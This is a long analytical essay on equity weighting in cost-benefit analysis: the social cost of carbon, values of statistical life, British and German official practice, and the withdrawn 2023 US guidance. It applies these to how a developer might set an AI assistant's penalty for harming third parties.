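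An assistant would face the same problem on a smaller scale. If it knew only a town's average income, it would tend to underestimate harms that cost every household the same amount, such as a fixed charge on an electricity bill. The error would be smaller for harms that grow with income.

### The price of a death

Deaths need separate treatment because they account for about half of GIVE's damage and have no market price. Analysts usually value them by what people would pay for a small reduction in their risk of dying, and richer people would pay more. *Normative Aspects in Modeling the Urgency of Climate Policy* (Zito Guerriero, Kapeller and Ankel-Peters, 2026) reports Bressler's calculation that this method makes one death in Ireland count as much as 76 deaths in Niger. Giving every life the same value would raise Bressler's social cost of carbon from $237 to $380. Applying equity weights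 to deaths and all other damage can raise it by a factor of 50.

The last result suggests that equity weights can overcorrect. Suppose the amount people would pay for safety is proportional to their income. If one person has a tenth of another's income, the monetary value assigned to their life is also a tenth as large. With η at 1, the poorer person gets ten times the weight, so the two deaths count equally. With η at 1.4, the poorer person's death counts 2.5 times as much. But the argument for weighting was about the value of money, which is no reason to think that a poorer person loses 2.5 times as much by dying.

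The American guidance avoided this by exempting risks of death from the weights, on the assumption that willingness to pay for safety rises with income exactly fast enough to cancel them. *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's Social Welfare Function*, a critique of the guidance, disputes the assumption and argues that, on current evidence, weighting the value of lives would protect people unequally. For an assistant, the simplest solution is to use one value of life for everybody and put no equity weight on it, because adding a weight would correct for income twice.

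### Most studies leave the weights out

Zito Guerriero and colleagues examined 515 studies with original estimates of the social cost of carbon. Almost 40 per cent of those published between 2000 and 2005 used some kind of equity weight, compared with fewer than 5 per cent of those published between 2020 and 2025. Yet weights raise the estimate in nearly every plausible scenario for how damage will fall across the world.

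The usual justification is the Kaldor-Hicks test, which a policy passes if the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. Zito Guerriero and colleagues cite a dilemma that the economist Amartya Sen posed for it. If the winners do compensate the losers, everyone is better off and the test isn't needed to show that the policy is good. If they don't, the policy passes even though it benefits some people by making others worse off, and those others gain nothing from compensation they could have received but didn't.

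Zito Guerriero and colleagues also point out that most of these studies are inconsistent. They discount damage to future people partly because those people will be richer, which accepts that a dollar is worth less to the rich, but they don't apply this principle when comparing Germany with Niger today. An economist could defend the difference by arguing that governments can redistribute between countries now but cannot send money back from the future, but this would require larger transfers between countries than actually take place.

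Some models with several regions do include weights, but these favour the rich. Negishi weights take their name from the economist Takashi Negishi, who proved in 1960 that the outcome of a competitive market also maximises a weighted sum of people's wellbeing. The weight on each person's wellbeing is

a = 1 / u′(y) = y^η.

With η at 1, the wellbeing of someone on $50,000 gets ten times the weight of the wellbeing of someone on $5,000. An extra dollar does ten times as much good for the poorer person, so the weighting cancels this difference and a dollar counts the same whoever receives it.

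For small changes, Negishi weights on wellbeing are equivalent to a weight of one on every dollar. An assistant that subtracts unweighted dollars of harm from its user's benefit is therefore implicitly using Negishi weights. Few developers would choose to multiply a rich person's wellbeing by ten if asked directly.

Modellers had practical reasons for using Negishi weights. *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (Lang, 2026) explains that a model that adds up everyone's wellbeing equally will recommend moving huge sums from rich regions to poor ones, which the designers of the RICE model thought politically unrealistic. Negishi weights remove any gain from such transfers. They also lead to the same carbon price everywhere, which cuts global emissions at the lowest cost in money. William Nordhaus, who helped to design RICE, has written that if the distribution of wealth is unacceptable,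 the maximisation is "purely algorithmic" and has no moral force.

That is a fair defence of a model that only simulates markets, but people often treat its results as recommendations. A modeller can also rule out transfers while weighting everyone's wellbeing equally, by adding a separate rule that no money may cross borders. Lang did this in RICE and compared the outcome with the Negishi version.

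With a single worldwide carbon price, equal weights on wellbeing raised the 2025 price by about 15 per cent. When Lang let the price vary by region, rich countries had higher prices and poor countries lower ones, and cumulative global emissions were 21 per cent lower than with Negishi weights. Much of the increase in the uniform price comes from Africa, which has the highest marginal damage and the fastest population growth. The best price for Africa is more than twice the best price for the United States. Lang compares the Negishi solution to "one dollar, one vote" and the equal-weight solution, roughly, to one person, one vote.

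The 15 per cent increase and the factor of eight both come from giving the poor more weight, but they differ mainly because of what gets weighted. Prest and colleagues weighted the damage and expressed it in dollars to a median American, which is the right comparison if an American pays to cut the emissions. A worldwide carbon price also imposes costs on people in poor countries, and giving those costs more weight largely offsets the extra weight on damage. Lang's theoretical model shows that equal weights could lower the price if cutting emissions were costly enough for poor countries.

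The same would happen with an assistant whose users are as poor as the people its actions harm. The eightfold figure applies only when a relatively rich person's benefit is weighed against the losses of mostly poorer people.

### Germany and the United Kingdom

Germany has the clearest official use of equity weights for carbon. Its environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, has recommended them since the first edition of its handbook in 2007. For a tonne emitted in 2025, Eser and colleagues recommend €990 if the analysis gives present and future generations equal weight, and €345 if it discounts future wellbeing by 1 per cent a year. They advise analysts to use one figure and test the result with the other. In July the agency confirmed figures of €1,000 and €350 for 2026 in its *UBA-Empfehlung zu den Klimakosten* (2026).

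The estimates come from an adapted version of GIVE that uses German income as the reference, so they value damage as if the whole world had Germany's average income. Eser and colleagues explain the reason with the example of houses destroyed by a storm. Rebuilding costs less in a poor country, so the damage is smaller in monetary terms, but the owners suffer at least as much and often lack insurance. In a simplified example, €1 of damage in a country with an average income of €500 counts ten times as much as €1 in a country with €5,000, which corresponds to an η of 1.

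The German method gives everyone in a country the same weight, with higher weights for poorer countries, so a poor household in Berlin gets the same weight as a rich one. The figures also leave out many kinds of damage, including conflict, migration and lost biodiversity. On its English page *Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, the Umweltbundesamt expects that including them would raise the estimate at least tenfold, a bigger change than the weights make in GIVE at an η of 1.4.

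A developer could easily misuse the German figure of €990 because it already contains equity weights. An assistant that multiplied it by another weight for the victims' poverty would count that poverty twice. If the assistant left other harms unweighted, carbon would look worse relative to smoke or noise simply because only the carbon figure was weighted.

The United Kingdom uses weights for public spending in general. The current edition of the Treasury's guidance on appraisal is HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), and the Treasury has withdrawn the earlier ones. It gives this formula:

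weight = (national median income / median income of the group)^1.3

Analysts first adjust incomes for household size, since a single person lives better than a family of four on the same money. A group with half the median income has a weight of about 2.5, and a group with twice the median has a weight of 0.4. Without weights, a project that gives £1 million to the first group and takes £2 million from the second has a net loss of £1 million. With weights, the gain counts as about £2.5 million and the loss as £0.8 million.

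The Treasury requires analysts to show unweighted results next to weighted ones, so that a minister can see how much the weights contribute. Analysts may also test how the result changes if they have misjudged the group's income. The effort should be proportionate to the likely effects, and the Treasury asks for estimates of welfare effects only where redistribution is a goal or the distributional effects are highly significant.

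British practice also uses different elasticities for different purposes. The weights use an elasticity of 1.3, but HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* on discounting uses 1.0. Anthoff and Emmerling did the reverse, using the lower of their two exponents for inequality between regions.

The formula is hard to apply to real projects because the first person to benefit may not keep the gain. A new railway station, for example, helps local tenants until their landlords raise the rent. The Department for Transport's *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal* (May 2026) deals with this transfer of benefits to other markets. Harms can move in the same way. If an assistant's orders raise a wholesaler's costs, the wholesaler may pass them on to customers with very different incomes.

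### The American guidance of 2023 and its withdrawal

The United States briefly allowed weights in the analysis of federal regulations. In November 2023, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued a new version of Circular A-4, its guidance on regulatory analysis. The circular suggested an η of 1.4 and measured each group's income against the national median. Agencies could make the weighted result their main analysis or show it beside a conventional one. If they used weights, they had to apply them to all costs and benefits except risks of death. A companion document, Circular A-94, extended this approach to other federal programmes.

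Agencies had little guidance on when to use the option. Prest and colleagues wrote in August 2024 that the US government had never used distributional weights in a cost-benefit analysis. The EPA's $190 figure was unweighted. The new method would have increased it eightfold, but no agency applied it.

The policy also had little time to take effect. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2023), the circular applied to proposed rules from March 1, 2024, and to most final rules only from January 1, 2025. On January 31, 2025, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14192* (White House, 2025), which directed the budget office to revoke the circular and reinstate the 2003 version. In April, the office's director revoked the companion document and restored its 1992 predecessor (Vought, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, 2025).

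On his first day in office, Trump signed *Executive Order 14154* (2025), which disbanded the working group responsible for the government's estimates of the social cost of carbon and withdrew its figures. The order called the calculation politicised and poorly grounded in science, and told the EPA to consider eliminating it from federal decisions.

On May 5, 2025, Clark (2025), in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, told agencies to consider greenhouse gases only where a statute plainly requires it, and then to do only the minimum required. Agencies should generally count only effects within the United States. Even those that have to estimate the quantity of emissions should not put a dollar value on the damage, and Clark expected the cases that need a dollar value to be "few to none".

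Clark's reason is that the estimates are too uncertain and would mislead the public. The memo lists doubts about the climate, future growth, population, technology and discount rates, but none about equity weights. Some of those doubts are serious. With a single model and a single η, the choice of discounting moves the estimate between $400 and $1,300. But if an agency puts no price on the damage, the total of a rule's costs and benefits is the same as if the agency were certain that the damage was zero.

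## The reference income and the user's own benefit

The official schemes for equity weights all use a national average or median as the reference income. A higher reference income gives everybody a larger weight, which has no effect on a decision if the analyst weights every cost and benefit. If the analyst weights only some of them, the choice of reference income alone can determine the decision.

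### A choice of unit

The formula for the weight shows why:

weight = (r / y)^η = r^η × y^(−η)

The income of the person affected, y, appears only in the last factor, and r^η is the same for everyone. Raising r therefore multiplies all the weighted costs and benefits by the same number, so it doesn't change whether a project's weighted benefits exceed its weighted costs. Prest and colleagues compare choosing a reference income to choosing a unit. Hammitt notes that only the ratio between different people's weights matters.

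Both sides of the comparison must use the same unit. Sugden (1999), in *Developing a consistent cost-benefit framework for multi-modal transport appraisal*, discusses a similar problem with sales taxes. British road planners could measure everything in prices before tax or everything in prices after tax, and Sugden thought the choice mattered no more than the choice between pounds and pence. But suppose a government spends £1 million, measured before tax, on a road that only saves people leisure time. Travellers value that time in shop prices, which include tax. If the tax averages 20 per cent, the time saved has to be worth £1.2 million to justify the road, and a planner who overlooked the difference would approve the road even if the time were worth only £1.1 million.

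With equity weights, the mismatch can be far larger than 20 per cent. Anthoff, Hepburn and Tol (2007), in *Equity Weighting and the Marginal Damage Costs of Climate Change*, calculated the damage from one extra tonne of carbon and expressed it relative to the average income of each of 16 world regions. The table gives some of their results for a scenario of fast economic growth, with η at 1 and no discounting for time alone. The last column, added here, takes a cost of $100 to an average American for avoiding that tonne and converts it into the same unit as the damage.

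| Reference income | Weighted damage per tonne of carbon | American cost of $100 in the same unit |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | $3.40 | $1.26 |
| World average | $50.30 | $18.70 |
| United States | $269.40 | $100 |
| Japan and South Korea | $354.20 | $131.50 |

The highest estimate is 104 times the lowest, though all four are for the same damage to the same people. The unweighted figure is $26.30, so weighting appears to reduce the damage when the reference region is poor enough. In every row, however, the damage is about 2.7 times the American cost, so avoiding the tonne is worthwhile.

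Changing the reference also never turns a harm into a benefit. When Anthoff and colleagues discounted future wellbeing by 3 per cent a year, their model estimated that an extra tonne would do slightly more good than harm in this scenario. The estimate was a net benefit for every reference region, ranging from $0.40 to $41.50.

It is a mistake to take the damage from one row and the cost from another. An American official who compared the world-average figure of $50.30 with an unconverted cost of $100 would wrongly reject the measure. Anthoff and colleagues warn of this confusion and recommend using the income of whoever is doing the analysis as the reference, so that the analyst's costs need no conversion.

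The reference income also has to stay fixed over time, or the discounting has to change with it. In an earlier study, Tol expressed each year's damage relative to that year's world average income but discounted it at each region's own rate. Correcting this mismatch raises the estimate in the same scenario from $26.20 to $50.30.

### Weighting only the harm

Analysts could avoid the problem by calculating in units of wellbeing instead of dollars. Anthoff and colleagues see nothing wrong with that in principle but consider it inconvenient, because an analyst often receives the other costs and benefits as totals, with no record of who bears or receives them. An assistant would be in a similar position, because it would see the user's saving as a dollar amount on an invoice, and it might apply the weighting formula only to the harm.

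No one seems to have published a calculation of what would follow. The examples below apply the results on carbon to an assistant and are only illustrations.

In the shopkeeper's case, the assistant can save its user $100 by placing an order that causes $20 of harm to people who earn $5,000 a year. So far we have given the harm a weight of ten and counted the shopkeeper's $100 at face value, which treats the shopkeeper as earning exactly the reference income of $50,000. The next table shows the effect of changing the reference income, and then of weighting the user's benefit too. η is 1 throughout.

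| User's benefit | Reference income | Weighted benefit | Weighted harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | $50,000 | $100 | $200 | Decline |
| Unweighted | $5,000 | $100 | $20 | Order |
| Weighted, user on $200,000 | $50,000 | $25 | $200 | Decline |
| Weighted, user on $200,000 | $5,000 | $2.50 | $20 | Decline |
| Weighted, user on $25,000 | $50,000 | $200 | $200 | Toss-up |
| Weighted, user on $25,000 | $5,000 | $20 | $20 | Toss-up |

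If the user's benefit is not weighted, lowering the reference income from $50,000 to $5,000 reverses the decision, although nothing has changed for the shopkeeper or the town. The switch happens at $25,000. An engineer could choose a figure above or below that just because it was the median income in a convenient dataset.

The error in partial weighting is clearest when both people have the same income, because there is no inequality to correct. Suppose the shopkeeper also earns $5,000. An unweighted sum favours the order, and so does a fully weighted one, because both sides get the same weight. An assistant that weights only the harm, with a reference income of $50,000, declines. It makes the opposite mistake when both people are rich. If the user and the person harmed both earn $200,000, the harm has a weight of a quarter, so the assistant would impose a $100 loss on that person to gain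 $30 for the user.

When the user's benefit is not weighted, the reference income r also affects how much harm to outsiders counts overall, because r^η multiplies all such harm. It works like the "caring coefficient" that some researchers have given to simulated agents. Doubling the reference income at an η of 1 doubles the penalty for every harm, whether it falls on a banker or a farm worker. A developer who treated the reference income as a technical setting would be deciding, without noticing, how much weight the assistant gives to third parties in general.

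The choice of reference income doesn't matter when the user gains equally from every option. If two suppliers charge the same price and one is upwind of a poorer town, the assistant only has to compare the harms, and the reference income cancels out.

### Weighting the user too

The last four rows of the table no longer depend on the reference. The harm is eight times the benefit for the user on $200,000 and equal to it for the user on $25,000.

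When η is 1, we can compare losses and gains without a reference income, because each counts as a share of the person's income. Each townsperson loses one cent out of an income of $5,000, and these shares add up to 0.4 per cent over 2,000 people. A saving of $100 is 0.05 per cent of the richer user's income and 0.4 per cent of the poorer user's.

The assistant therefore gives less weight to a dollar saved by a rich user than to a dollar saved by a poor one. The next table gives the smallest saving for which it would place the order, which causes the town $20 of harm.

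| User's income | η = 0.7 | η = 1 | η = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| $25,000 | $62 | $100 | $190 |
| $50,000 | $100 | $200 | $500 |
| $200,000 | $265 | $800 | $3,500 |

A customer earning $200,000 would probably look for another assistant after learning that theirs had turned down a $3,000 saving to avoid $20 of harm from smoke.

Anthoff and Tol (2010), in *On International Equity Weights and National Decision Making on Climate Change*, raise the same objection on behalf of governments. Equity weights suit a benevolent planner for the whole world, but a rich country's government that uses them plays down the effects on its own voters and emphasises those on foreigners. Changing the reference income can't answer this objection, because raising the voters' weight to one would raise the foreigners' weights in the same proportion.

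The objection that a lower weight is disloyal to a rich user is weaker when the benefit isn't money. Suppose an assistant can save its user an hour. A user on $200,000 might pay $100 for that and a user on $25,000 might pay $12.50, in proportion to their incomes. With a reference income of $50,000 and η at 1, both hours are worth $25 after weighting. The rich user's hour counts as much as anyone else's, and the user loses only the advantage of being able to pay more for it. This defense doesn't apply to a cash saving, where the case for the lower weight has to be that the rich user needs the money less.

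Extra loyalty to poor users can also have awkward results. Suppose a user with an income of $5,000 could gain $20 by an action that costs people with incomes of $50,000 a total of $100. With a reference income of $50,000, the gain counts as $200 and the harm as $100, so the assistant goes ahead. This fails the Kaldor-Hicks test, since the user couldn't compensate the losers even with the whole gain. A utilitarian may accept that in principle, but an assistant willing to make richer strangers lose $100 so that its own user gains $20 would need firm, separate rules against cheating and theft.

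Capping the weights makes the decision depend on the reference income again, even when the assistant weights everyone. The limits of 5 and 0.2 in the Equitable Growth report apply to weights measured from a particular reference. For the user on $200,000 and a reference of $50,000, the upper limit reduces the weighted harm to $100, against a weighted benefit of $25, so the assistant would clearly refuse. With a reference of $5,000, the lower limit raises the user's weight from 0.025 to 0.2, and the harm and benefit are equal at $20. A developer who wants caps without this inconsistency could instead limit the ratio between any two people's weights, which doesn't depend on the reference.

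### Treating every user as having the same income

An assistant could weight the user's benefit as if every user earned the same amount, say $50,000. It would then give the same answer to everyone who made the same request with the same saving at stake, without needing to know anything about their finances.

British transport planning provides a precedent. Goodwin (2014), in *Is the ‘Equity Value of Time’ Inequitable?*, describes the "equity value of time", which assumes that all travellers benefit equally from each minute saved outside work. (For travel during working hours, planners assume that the time of higher earners is worth more.) Sugden argued that this standard value was incompatible with the logic of cost-benefit analysis and recommended values based on travellers' behaviour.

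If an appraisal values every hour at a standard £10 and a well-paid driver gladly pays a £15 toll to save an hour, it records a £5 loss for a driver who is better off. An assistant that valued its user's time at a standard rate would make similar mistakes, such as advising a busy surgeon against paying for faster delivery. It could avoid them by using the surgeon's own valuation when nobody else is affected and the standard one only when weighing the surgeon's benefit against harm to outsiders. But it would then value the same hour in two different ways, and its choices could become hard to explain.

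Using a nominal income of $50,000 for users is arithmetically equivalent to leaving them unweighted and setting the reference at $50,000. The advantage of a nominal income is that it describes users, so the developer can compare it with what they actually earn. If half of them earn $25,000 and half earn $75,000, with η at 1 and the same savings at stake for both groups, the right nominal income is $37,500. This is below their average income of $50,000 because the poorer half has larger weights.

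An assistant that assigns every user the same nominal income is wrong about nearly all of them. It refuses some orders from poor users that would do more good than harm, and places some from rich users that do more harm than good. Lang finds a similar loss in climate policy, where cutting emissions with a uniform carbon price reduces wellbeing more than cutting them with prices that are higher in rich countries. Whether the loss is acceptable for an assistant depends on how much its users' incomes vary. For software that a firm sells only to accountants in one city, a nominal income might be close enough.

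### Using the user's country

One possible compromise, based on Germany's method, is to leave the user's benefit unweighted and use the average or median income of the user's country as the reference. Online services often have the user's country on record already, so the loss of privacy is small.

The differences between countries would be large. If the reference incomes are Anthoff and Emmerling's figures for output per head and η is 1, the $20 of harm from smoke counts as $204 when the assistant orders for an American shopkeeper, $31 for one in the Chinese region and $11 for one in sub-Saharan Africa. The assistant would decline the order for the American and place it for the other two. Full weighting would give roughly the same results for a typical person in each place.

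The rule fails for users whose income is far from their country's average. A user on $200,000 in a country with an average income of $5,000 would get the order, even though full weighting puts the harm at eight times the benefit. An American on $10,000 would not get it, although full weighting puts the harm at only $40 for every $100 of benefit, in that user's own dollars. The rule most favors rich people in poor countries, which is hard to reconcile with the purpose of equity weights. It would also give companies a reason to register their accounts wherever the average income is lowest.

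### Defending a weight on harms alone

A developer could keep the user's benefit at face value on principle, because an assistant works for its user rather than as an impartial planner. Anthoff and Tol treat governments similarly, counting effects at home at their ordinary domestic value. They offer four principles for effects abroad. A government can ignore those effects (sovereignty), sympathise with whoever suffers (altruism), feel guilty about damage it has caused (the good neighbour), or pay for that damage (liability).

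The good neighbour is the closest model for an assistant's penalty, because the penalty concerns harm that the assistant causes and cannot practically compensate for. In Anthoff and Tol's calculations, a rich region that acts as a good neighbour faces a much higher cost of carbon than the ordinary equity-weighted one, and a poor region faces a lower one. The carbon taxes that a government could defend differ by up to a factor of 70, depending on the region and the principle. Anthoff and Tol leave the choice of principle to politics.

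These principles support treating the user and outsiders differently, but they don't justify a reference of $50,000. The developer would have to defend that figure as a decision about how strongly to protect outsiders. It would be clearer to state that decision openly as one multiplier for all third parties, with equity weights that average one among them. If the multiplier is 3, the assistant treats $1 of typical harm as $3, and the equity weights only shift protection from richer third parties to poorer ones. This needs no information about the user. The assistant would still sometimes refuse a poor user's order that harms equally poor people, but the refusal would follow from a stated rule about outsiders, which anyone who thought 3 was too high could dispute.

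### Accepting the difference

Of these options, only full weighting fully applies the welfare argument. It treats equally poor people equally, and if there are no caps, the choice of reference income cannot affect it. It also needs the most information, because the assistant would have to ask users what they earn or infer it from what they buy and where they live. Many people would object to either, especially if the assistant used their income to decide how hard to work for them.

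Users would also have a reason to understate their income. At an η of 1, a user who earned $200,000 but claimed to earn $25,000 would get eight times the weight, and at 1.4 about eighteen times. Broad income bands would reduce the personal data collected but make the weight jump at every boundary, where a small raise could change what the assistant agrees to do. The developer would also have to tell its best-paying customers that their savings counted for less.

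A business may have no single income to use, because the shopkeeper might keep the $100, pass it on in lower prices or spend it on wages. If the $100 goes to customers with incomes of $10,000 a year and the reference income is $50,000, it gets a weight of 5 and counts as $500. The assistant should then place the order even if the shopkeeper is rich.

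## Poverty, vulnerability and distance as separate reasons

All the weights so far depend only on income. People who want an assistant to protect outsiders usually also have in mind the sick, people who live beside busy roads and people in distant countries. These groups overlap a great deal. Bressler (2025), in *Breaking Down the Mortality and Social Cost of Carbon*, estimates that 83 per cent of the deaths from an extra tonne of carbon dioxide will happen in low-income and lower-middle-income countries, and only 2 per cent in the western hemisphere. Most of the victims are poor, badly protected from heat and far from a user in New York. But poverty, vulnerability and distance affect different parts of the calculation, so one large multiplier can't account for all three.

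Losing a dollar harms a poor person more than a rich one. This is the argument for equity weights, and it concerns only income.

Vulnerable people tend to suffer more harm. They may be more exposed, like a family whose windows open onto a main road. The same exposure may injure them more, for example if they have asthma and breathe exhaust fumes. Or they may recover more slowly because they can't afford medicine or time off work.

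Distance changes neither of these, once the estimate allows for smoke thinning as it drifts. It does raise the questions of standing (whether an analysis counts a person's costs and benefits at all) and of whether people may favour those near to them, such as neighbours or compatriots.

### Four people on one street

Suppose an assistant plans routes for a delivery firm in a town that straddles a national border. It can save the firm time by sending vans down a residential street, where four people would breathe equal amounts of exhaust. This exposure makes a healthy person cough for one hour and a person with asthma for ten. Everyone would give up 0.01 per cent of a year's income to avoid an hour of coughing, which is $5 for someone on $50,000 and 50 cents for someone on $5,000. These numbers are invented. The equity weights use a reference income of $50,000 and an η of 1.

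| Person | Income | Hours of coughing | Willingness to pay | With an equity weight | With a further tenfold weight for asthma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich asthmatic | $50,000 | 10 | $50 | $50 | $500 |
| Poor healthy neighbour | $5,000 | 1 | $0.50 | $5 | $5 |
| Poor asthmatic | $5,000 | 10 | $5 | $50 | $500 |
| Poor healthy person across the border | $5,000 | 1 | $0.50 | $5 | $5 |

With the equity weight, an hour of coughing counts as $5 for everybody. The harm to the two asthmatics still counts ten times as much as the harm to the healthy people because the asthmatics cough for ten times as long.

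The last column counts each asthmatic's ten hours of coughing as a hundred. An assistant using it would therefore cause 50 hours of coughing to prevent ten. To spare one asthmatic, it would switch to a street where 50 healthy people would each cough for an hour, because it would value their harm at $250 (50 times $5) and the asthmatic's at $500.

The rich asthmatic is a useful test because this person is vulnerable but not poor, and many rules that mention "vulnerable people" are really about poor people. The person across the border lives a few metres from the poor healthy neighbour and has the same income, exposure and injury, so only the border could explain the assistant treating them differently.

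### Counting vulnerability twice

Asthma belongs in the estimate of harm, h in the penalty, and many estimates already include this kind of vulnerability. Agarwala and Tol (2026), in *Liabilities for the social cost of carbon*, assume that climate change takes a larger share of income from poorer countries. In their main model, a country with 1 per cent more income loses a share about 0.36 per cent smaller. A country with a tenth of another's income therefore loses a share 2.3 times as large.

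This means that if someone on $50,000 loses 1 per cent of their income, or $500, someone on $5,000 loses 2.3 per cent, or $115. An equity weight of ten turns the $115 into $1,150, which already reflects both the poorer person's greater vulnerability and the greater value of their dollars. A developer who then multiplied it by 2.3 for vulnerability would count vulnerability twice and get about $2,600.

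Vulnerability can greatly change the harm from emissions even before anyone applies an equity weight. Bressler estimates that it takes 7,309 tonnes of carbon dioxide to cause one expected death by 2300 if people become less vulnerable to heat as they grow richer, but only 2,542 tonnes if they remain as vulnerable as they are today. The same emissions therefore cause nearly three times as many expected deaths if vulnerability doesn't fall.

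Slow recovery is the hardest kind of vulnerability to separate from poverty. Suppose the poor asthmatic misses a shift and loses $40 in wages. The equity weight raises this loss to $400 because the $40 would have gone on food or rent. If the developer also adds a sum for the meals the person skips, they count the same loss twice. But a late-payment fee is a further loss and belongs in the estimate, and so does the extra time the person is ill because they could not afford an inhaler.

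A multiplier for vulnerability is legitimate when the estimate of harm is only an average. On a street where one person in ten has asthma, for example, the average resident might cough for 1.9 hours. If an assistant knows only this average and then learns which residents have asthma, it should multiply the average by about 5.3 for each of them and by about 0.53 for everyone else. A developer who raises the figure for residents with asthma but doesn't lower it for the others will overstate the total harm by more than 40 per cent.

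### What a separate weight could still express

We can test whether a vulnerability weight adds anything by holding the injury fixed. Suppose noise from the vans also makes each of the four people lose an hour of sleep, and the loss is equally bad for all of them. Since the losses are equal, someone who still wants the asthmatics' hour to count for more probably wants to give them priority because their lives are already harder, which is the prioritarian view.

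The prioritarian weights described earlier used income to measure how well off people are, but Adler and colleagues note that a measure of wellbeing can include health, length of life and surroundings. If asthma lowers a person's wellbeing by a fifth, the degree of priority the British public favoured in the 2026 survey would give their lost hour about 11 per cent more weight, far short of a factor of ten.

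Priority also depends on a person's whole situation. A rich person with asthma may well have a better life overall than a poor, healthy neighbour. A prioritarian would then give extra weight to the neighbour, while a rule that favoured "the vulnerable" would give it to the person with asthma.

A weight could also express injustice. In *Philosophy protects the climate*, the philosopher John Broome (2025) describes people, mostly in rich countries, who cause emissions for their own benefit and harm people, mostly in poor countries, who contribute little to the problem. He calls this an injustice done by the rich to the poor. On the street, a resident who never orders from the delivery firm gets nothing in return for the coughing, unlike a resident who does. A weight based on this difference could apply to the rich asthmatic too.

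The penalty exists because third parties usually suffer harm without sharing the benefit. A developer who added another weight for the same fact would have to explain why it should count twice.

### The value of a small risk

Analysts value deaths by starting from what people would pay to reduce small risks. American agencies estimate that a person on an average income would pay about $1,100 to lower their risk of dying by one in 10,000. If 10,000 people each paid that, they would spend $11 million and prevent one death on average. Economists call the $11 million the value of a statistical life, because nobody knows in advance whose life will be saved. Bressler and Heal (2022), in *Valuing Excess Deaths Caused by Climate Change*, stress that this figure describes what people would pay for safety, and that a government can use a different one when it values deaths.

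Poorer people would pay less. The income elasticity of the value of a statistical life, ε, measures how much less: when income rises by 1 per cent, the value rises by about ε per cent. If V is the value at the reference income r, then for a person with income y,

value = V × (y / r)^ε.

Multiplying this by the equity weight, (y / r)^(−η), gives

weighted value = V × (y / r)^(ε−η).

If ε and η are equal, the exponent is zero and every life counts as V. If η is larger than ε, a poorer person's life counts for more than a richer person's, and if η is smaller, it counts for less. The table shows the results, as multiples of V, for someone with a tenth of the reference income.

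| ε | η | Unweighted value | Weighted value | Equal value for all, then weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 25 |
| 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.04 | 1 | 25 |

A developer who applies an equity weight to a value of life that is already the same for everyone corrects for income twice. The last column shows the size of the resulting error. With V at $11 million and η at 1.4, the death of someone with an income of $5,000 would count as about $276 million.

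Bressler's results match the algebra. He follows the EPA in setting ε at 1, a standard figure in policy analysis. When η is also 1, deaths add $427 to the social cost of carbon whether he gives every life the world-average value or values lives by income and then applies equity weights, with world average income as the reference. In his main run, η is 1.4 and the two methods give $287 and $438 respectively, so equity weighting values the average death at about one and a half times the world-average value.

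His results also correct a figure given earlier. Zito Guerriero and colleagues attribute a fiftyfold increase in his social cost of carbon to equity weights, but that increase, from $237 to $11,839, includes the effect of giving priority to the worse off. Income weights alone raise the estimate to $3,567 (fifteenfold) if the reference is average American income, and to $574 if it is world average income.

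### When people pay for their own safety

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects to using one value of life everywhere. Bressler and Heal give his example of people who would pay at most $50 to avoid a small risk. A government that makes them pay $70 to avoid it leaves them worse off by their own judgement and overrides their choice about how to spend their money. Bressler and Heal apply the point to a charity that builds roads in the Congo. If it valued traffic deaths at the German figure, 87 times the Congolese one, it would probably never build a road, however much people there wanted one.

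The objection applies only when the same people pay the cost and get the benefit. In another of Bressler and Heal's examples, a factory pollutes a poor community that gets nothing from it. The residents would pay for safety at a rate of $5 million per life, compared with a national average of $11 million. Using the higher figure might stop the factory, which would protect the residents at no cost to them. An assistant's penalty for harming third parties usually concerns people in this position. When the assistant advises a user about the user's own risks, Sunstein's argument applies in full, and the user's own valuation is the right one.

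Some third parties receive both the harm and a benefit. Suppose deliveries to a neighbourhood where everyone earns $5,000 save the residents $30,000 a year in total, and the vans create a one-in-100 chance of a death there. With ε at 1, the residents value a life at $1.1 million, so the risk is equivalent to an $11,000 loss for them and they would welcome the vans. An assistant that values every life at $11 million but leaves money unweighted would compare $110,000 of harm with $30,000 of savings and decide against the deliveries. If it also gave the savings their equity weight of ten, it would compare $110,000 with $300,000 and approve them.

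A single value of life therefore works well only if the assistant also weights the same people's gains and losses of money. Bressler and Heal criticize American practice on this ground, since it has long used one value of life for all Americans and no weights on anything else. They conclude that weighting everything is best. In the abstract of their revised version, *Valuing Deaths Caused by Climate Change*, they are more cautious. They find the arguments for equal values and for full weighting stronger for global harms, and recommend reporting the number of deaths before putting any price on them. An assistant's developer could likewise record expected deaths and illnesses separately from the penalty.

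### The dispute of 1995

Unequal values of life caused an international row in 1995. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the world's governments, was preparing its second report. A group of economists that included David Pearce of University College London had estimated the damage from global warming. According to The Independent, the calculations valued a life at £940,000 in Europe and North America, £180,000 in the former Soviet Union and £62,500 in developing countries, where most of the deaths would occur. (Bressler and Heal give the ratio between rich and poor countries in the draft as ten to one, not fifteen to one.)

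At a meeting in Geneva that July, the governments of India, China, Cuba, Brazil and Peru said the work "contained errors", Down To Earth reported. India's environment minister called the approach "absurd and discriminatory". Much of the protest came from Aubrey Meyer of the Global Commons Institute, who published a rival calculation with Cooper that September, *A Recalculation of the Social Costs of Climate Change*. The Independent reported that the official estimate put the damage at 1.5 to 2 per cent, while calculations that valued all lives equally and added other missing factors put the loss at up to a quarter of the world's wealth each year.

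New Scientist's *Global row over value of human life* (1995) reports Meyer's further, technical objection that the economists valued future lives as if poor countries would stay poor, while other IPCC work assumed those countries would grow richer. He was right that this was inconsistent, but the inconsistency does not affect the value of a death when equity weights are applied and ε equals η, because the victim's income then cancels out.

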